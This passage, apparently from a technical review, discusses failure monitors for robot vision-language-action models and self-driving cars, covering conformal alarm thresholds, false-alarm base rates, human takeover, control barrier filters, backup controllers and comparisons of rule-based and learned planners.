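The chair test had only ten successful and ten failed runs, so each run changes a percentage by ten points. The times count from the start of the run. Agia points out that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. The progress check is also slow, because its vision-language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer.

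Good results on one robot may not carry over to another. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% for FLOAT over four tasks, more than 20% better than STAC, which had done well on Agia's boxes. That average doesn't match their separate comparison, where FLOAT's accuracy was 80% for the mug and 95% for the marbles. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 94%. FLOAT raised one false alarm because the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug that it eventually hung correctly.

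A VLA's internal features are currently the most promising signal for detecting its failures. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) compared monitors on 600 runs and found that those using these features detected failures best overall. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) suggests that the features contain signs of coming failure that are not visible in the images or the actions. Some of these monitors need labelled failures for training, but *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does not. It raises an alarm if the features are unlikely given the training data or if successive plans are inconsistent, and it is fast enough to run alongside the model.

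A monitor trained on the moments before a failure can raise the alarm earlier. VLA-TuG, the monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), used this approach to improve early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier learned method at the same false-alarm rate. It also predicts the type of failure, which helps in choosing a response. However, in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues caution that signals from inside a model describe the model and are only indirectly related to whether the task succeeds.

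### Setting the alarm threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction is a way to choose this threshold from successful runs alone, without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. With $n$ successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

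and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a 5% target, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because a new successful run that resembles the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. A 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs. Agia calibrated the chair monitor on ten, so even a threshold at the highest score can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most one in 11, about 9%.

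The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and about one set in 20 leads to an actual false-alarm rate above 9%. The calculation doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, because it included no failed runs.

The most serious limitation is that new runs must resemble the old ones. A monitor is most needed when the lighting, objects or traffic have changed, but those changes can also shift the scores of successful runs. Agia's detectors of unfamiliar input had thresholds set at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, but this did not prevent the false alarms with new boxes. Such changes can also hide failures by lowering their scores.

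VLA-TuG handles such changes better. It sets limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, these limits held in at most 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods tested.

### When most alarms are false

Rare failures cause the same problem as rare backdoor triggers, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails and a monitor catches 90% of failures. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 90. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the 99,900 successful runs, which makes 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

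$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction requires more than 1,100 successful runs to set a threshold that strict.

Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on what each alarm saves or costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied robots that stop and start again whenever the alarm sounds. In a simplified notation, the highest false-alarm rate at which this pays is

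$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot d\cdot\frac{S}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the monitor catches, $S$ is the average saving from stopping a failed run early, and $L$ is the average loss from restarting a run that would have succeeded.

In the main simulated tests, even a monitor that caught every failure immediately would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 3%. The limit is this low mainly because a needless restart lost roughly five times as much as an early stop saved. Failures were not especially rare, since OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of its 481 runs. In 15 comparisons using real monitors, acting on the alarms never gave a net saving over ignoring them, although most of those monitors had scored well on the usual measures of detection.

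These failures only waste time. If preventing a crash is worth 100 needless stops, the monitor in the base-rate example would be worth using at any false-alarm rate below about 9%. Its rate is under that limit, so it would be worth using even though fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. This assumes that each alarm comes early enough to prevent the crash and that needless stops are harmless, but a needless stop on a motorway may cause harm.

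An early alarm is useful only if it is followed by a response that works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved moments from the 66 failed runs and tried again from each. In 14 of the runs, the robot had an even chance of success from at least one saved moment if the model carried on as before. This rose to 34 runs when they also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses and backs away before the model resumes. In the other 32 runs, neither response gave an even chance from any saved moment. Under some other conditions, the scripted recovery made the results worse.

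### Handing control to a person

In ARMADA, the system that Yu and colleagues built around FLOAT, a robot requests help only when the monitor raises an alarm. The request joins a queue for the next free operator. Before the operator takes over by remote control, the robot moves back to an earlier position while a person resets the scene, because even the operator may find it hard to pick up, for example, a mug lying on its side. The recorded takeovers then become training data.

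Over three rounds on four real tasks, ARMADA raised the success rate by 25.9% on average. The paper claims a more than fourfold increase, but this compares ARMADA's gain with that of Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person to watch all the time. The share of operation under human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius, though ARMADA needed more help at the start. Running three robots at once produced more than twice as much operator data in the same time as running one.

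These results show that a person need not watch every robot, but Yu and colleagues don't report how fast people respond. A stationary robot arm can usually wait for help, unless it is already dropping something. False alarms can also fill the queue. If 50 robots each did 20 runs an hour, the monitor from the base-rate example would raise about 51 alarms an hour, and only about one of them would be for a real failure.

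A car driver has much less time. Suppose a driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. At 50 km/h the car travels 35 metres in that time and about another 16 while braking hard, so an alarm about an obstacle 40 metres away comes too late for the driver, though an automatic brake could still stop the car. The last-moment alerts in some of Tesla's poor-visibility crashes left the driver even less time.

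### Safety filters and backup controllers

A filter can use a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit of safety. In every safe state $x$, at least one available action $u$ must satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes if the machine takes that action, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The value of $h$ may fall, but it must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The filter leaves the model's action alone if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does.

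For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let $d$ be the gap, $v$ the speed and $b$ the hardest possible braking. The braking distance is $v^2/2b$, so a suitable function is the part of the gap that would be left over, $h = d - v^2/2b$. Working out $\dot h$ turns the inequality into a limit on the acceleration $a$:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At a speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with $b = 6$ metres per second squared and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the braking distance is 18.75 metres. With a gap of 50 metres, the filter allows accelerations up to 6.5 metres per second squared, which leaves the model almost unrestricted. At 30 metres, the car must brake at 1.5 or more. At 18.75 metres, the gap equals the braking distance and the car must brake fully.

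A backup controller can also contain a failure. Engineers write a very simple controller, for example one that stops the car in its lane, and verify it with methods that could not handle the large model. Before each action, a program checks whether the backup could still stop the car safely afterwards. Suppose the same car is 20 metres from the obstacle and the model's next action would hold its speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave 18.5 metres, which is less than the braking distance, so the backup takes over while the car can still stop in time.

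Both methods need forecasts when obstacles move, and conformal prediction can add a safety margin. If the 95th smallest of 99 past forecast errors is 0.8 metres, the car keeps an extra 0.8 metres away. Wan and colleagues explain that the margin comes from errors on held-out examples so, like an alarm threshold, it is reliable only if new traffic resembles those examples.

Such layers help existing driving models but don't make them safe. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left a learned planner called VAD unchanged and added software that adjusts its plans and discards any that come too close to another vehicle's predicted path. If no plan is left, the car follows the centre of its route, and a separate rule brakes for obstacles ahead. On the Bench2Drive benchmark, collisions fell from 117 to 97. Average route completion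 rose from 55.7% to 71.5%, so collisions relative to distance driven fell by roughly a third.

Stricter checks would have made the car rely on its backup far more often. In a test on recorded moments, no plan was acceptable 11.2% of the time when each plan was checked only against the most likely movement of every other vehicle. This rose to 22.6% when each plan was checked against every movement with a probability of at least 10%.

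In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), a guard based on traffic rules produced larger improvements, raising task success by 15% and reducing safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, again without retraining the driving model.

### Rule-based planners

A developer can also replace the learned planner with a rule-based one. *NavSafe-∞*, a September 2026 benchmark by Bao, Ruan and colleagues, compared the two kinds of planner in photorealistic simulation, using 280 scenarios based on real driving logs and covering 28 kinds of traffic event. Gao and colleagues report that a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned models in 62%. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each run starts with two seconds of the recorded drive and continues until the car succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

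Looking inside a learned planner to pick the best of its plans has so far closed little of this gap. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), this method raised one model's success rate on the same benchmark from 29.4% to 31.1%. In AlpaSim, the method improved Alpamayo 1.5's overall score but slightly increased its collisions.

Comparisons between rule-based and learned planners can be unfair, because the rule-based ones often receive the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, removed that advantage by writing 16 textbook planners and giving them only what UniAD's own vision system had detected. In the HUGSIM simulator, nine scored higher than UniAD's learned planner and seven scored lower, although none had been tuned for that simulator. The best one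 searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimises steering and speed along it. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner.

| Vehicle added to the scene | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing car | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming car | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Car driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Car steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

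The textbook planner started more slowly, but caution alone doesn't explain its lead, which was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds. The simulator may have raised its score slightly, because HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. UniAD is also an older model, and the newer WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

Learned planners do better in several other tests. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, ahead of the recorded human drivers at 94.8 and PDM-Closed, a well-known rule-based planner, at 89.1. Both planners received the true positions of other road users. In the traffic-sign tests by Smirnova and colleagues, the best planner with hand-written constraints scored 80.0% overall, compared with 72.3% for a planner trained to imitate runs by planners of that kind. In scenarios with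 obstacles, however, the imitating planner beat every planner with hand-written constraints. It was the only clone of the two learned planners, and it had copied programs instead of people.

Combining learned and rule-based planning often works best. On a difficult set of nuPlan scenarios with reacting traffic, a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scored 69.2, PDM-Closed 75.2 and Look's best textbook planner 79.3. Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement of its plans scored 82.0.

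### Perception and forgotten rules

Filters, backup controllers and rule-based planners can all fail when their information about the surroundings is wrong. In Look's study, UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed 31 of those runs with the same detections, so the learned planner was at fault in them. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, and a better planner alone might not have helped. Neither planner could handle a car that steered towards it, because UniAD did not forecast the turn.

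The braking filter depends on perception in the same way. If glare hides the car ahead, the filter has no gap to put into its formula, and a filter that uses the same cameras as the model will fail at the same moment. A separate radar would make that less likely. The formula also needs the right value for how hard the car can brake. If it assumes 6 metres per second squared but a wet road allows only 4, a car travelling at 54 km/h that starts full braking 18.75 metres from an obstacle will hit it at about 31 km/h.

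Someone also has to think of each limit in advance. As with the poisoned robot arms, limits on movement and force don't stop a gripper from opening too early. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so a blocked lane can leave it stuck. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, found that many driving scenarios regarded as hard needed only missing manoeuvres such as lane changes. They wrote a new rule-based planner that changes lanes and, when its way is blocked, relaxes the rules about staying on its own side of the road. They added a learned planner based on a language model for situations where it is unclear who should go first, because they doubted that anyone could write enough rules to cover them.
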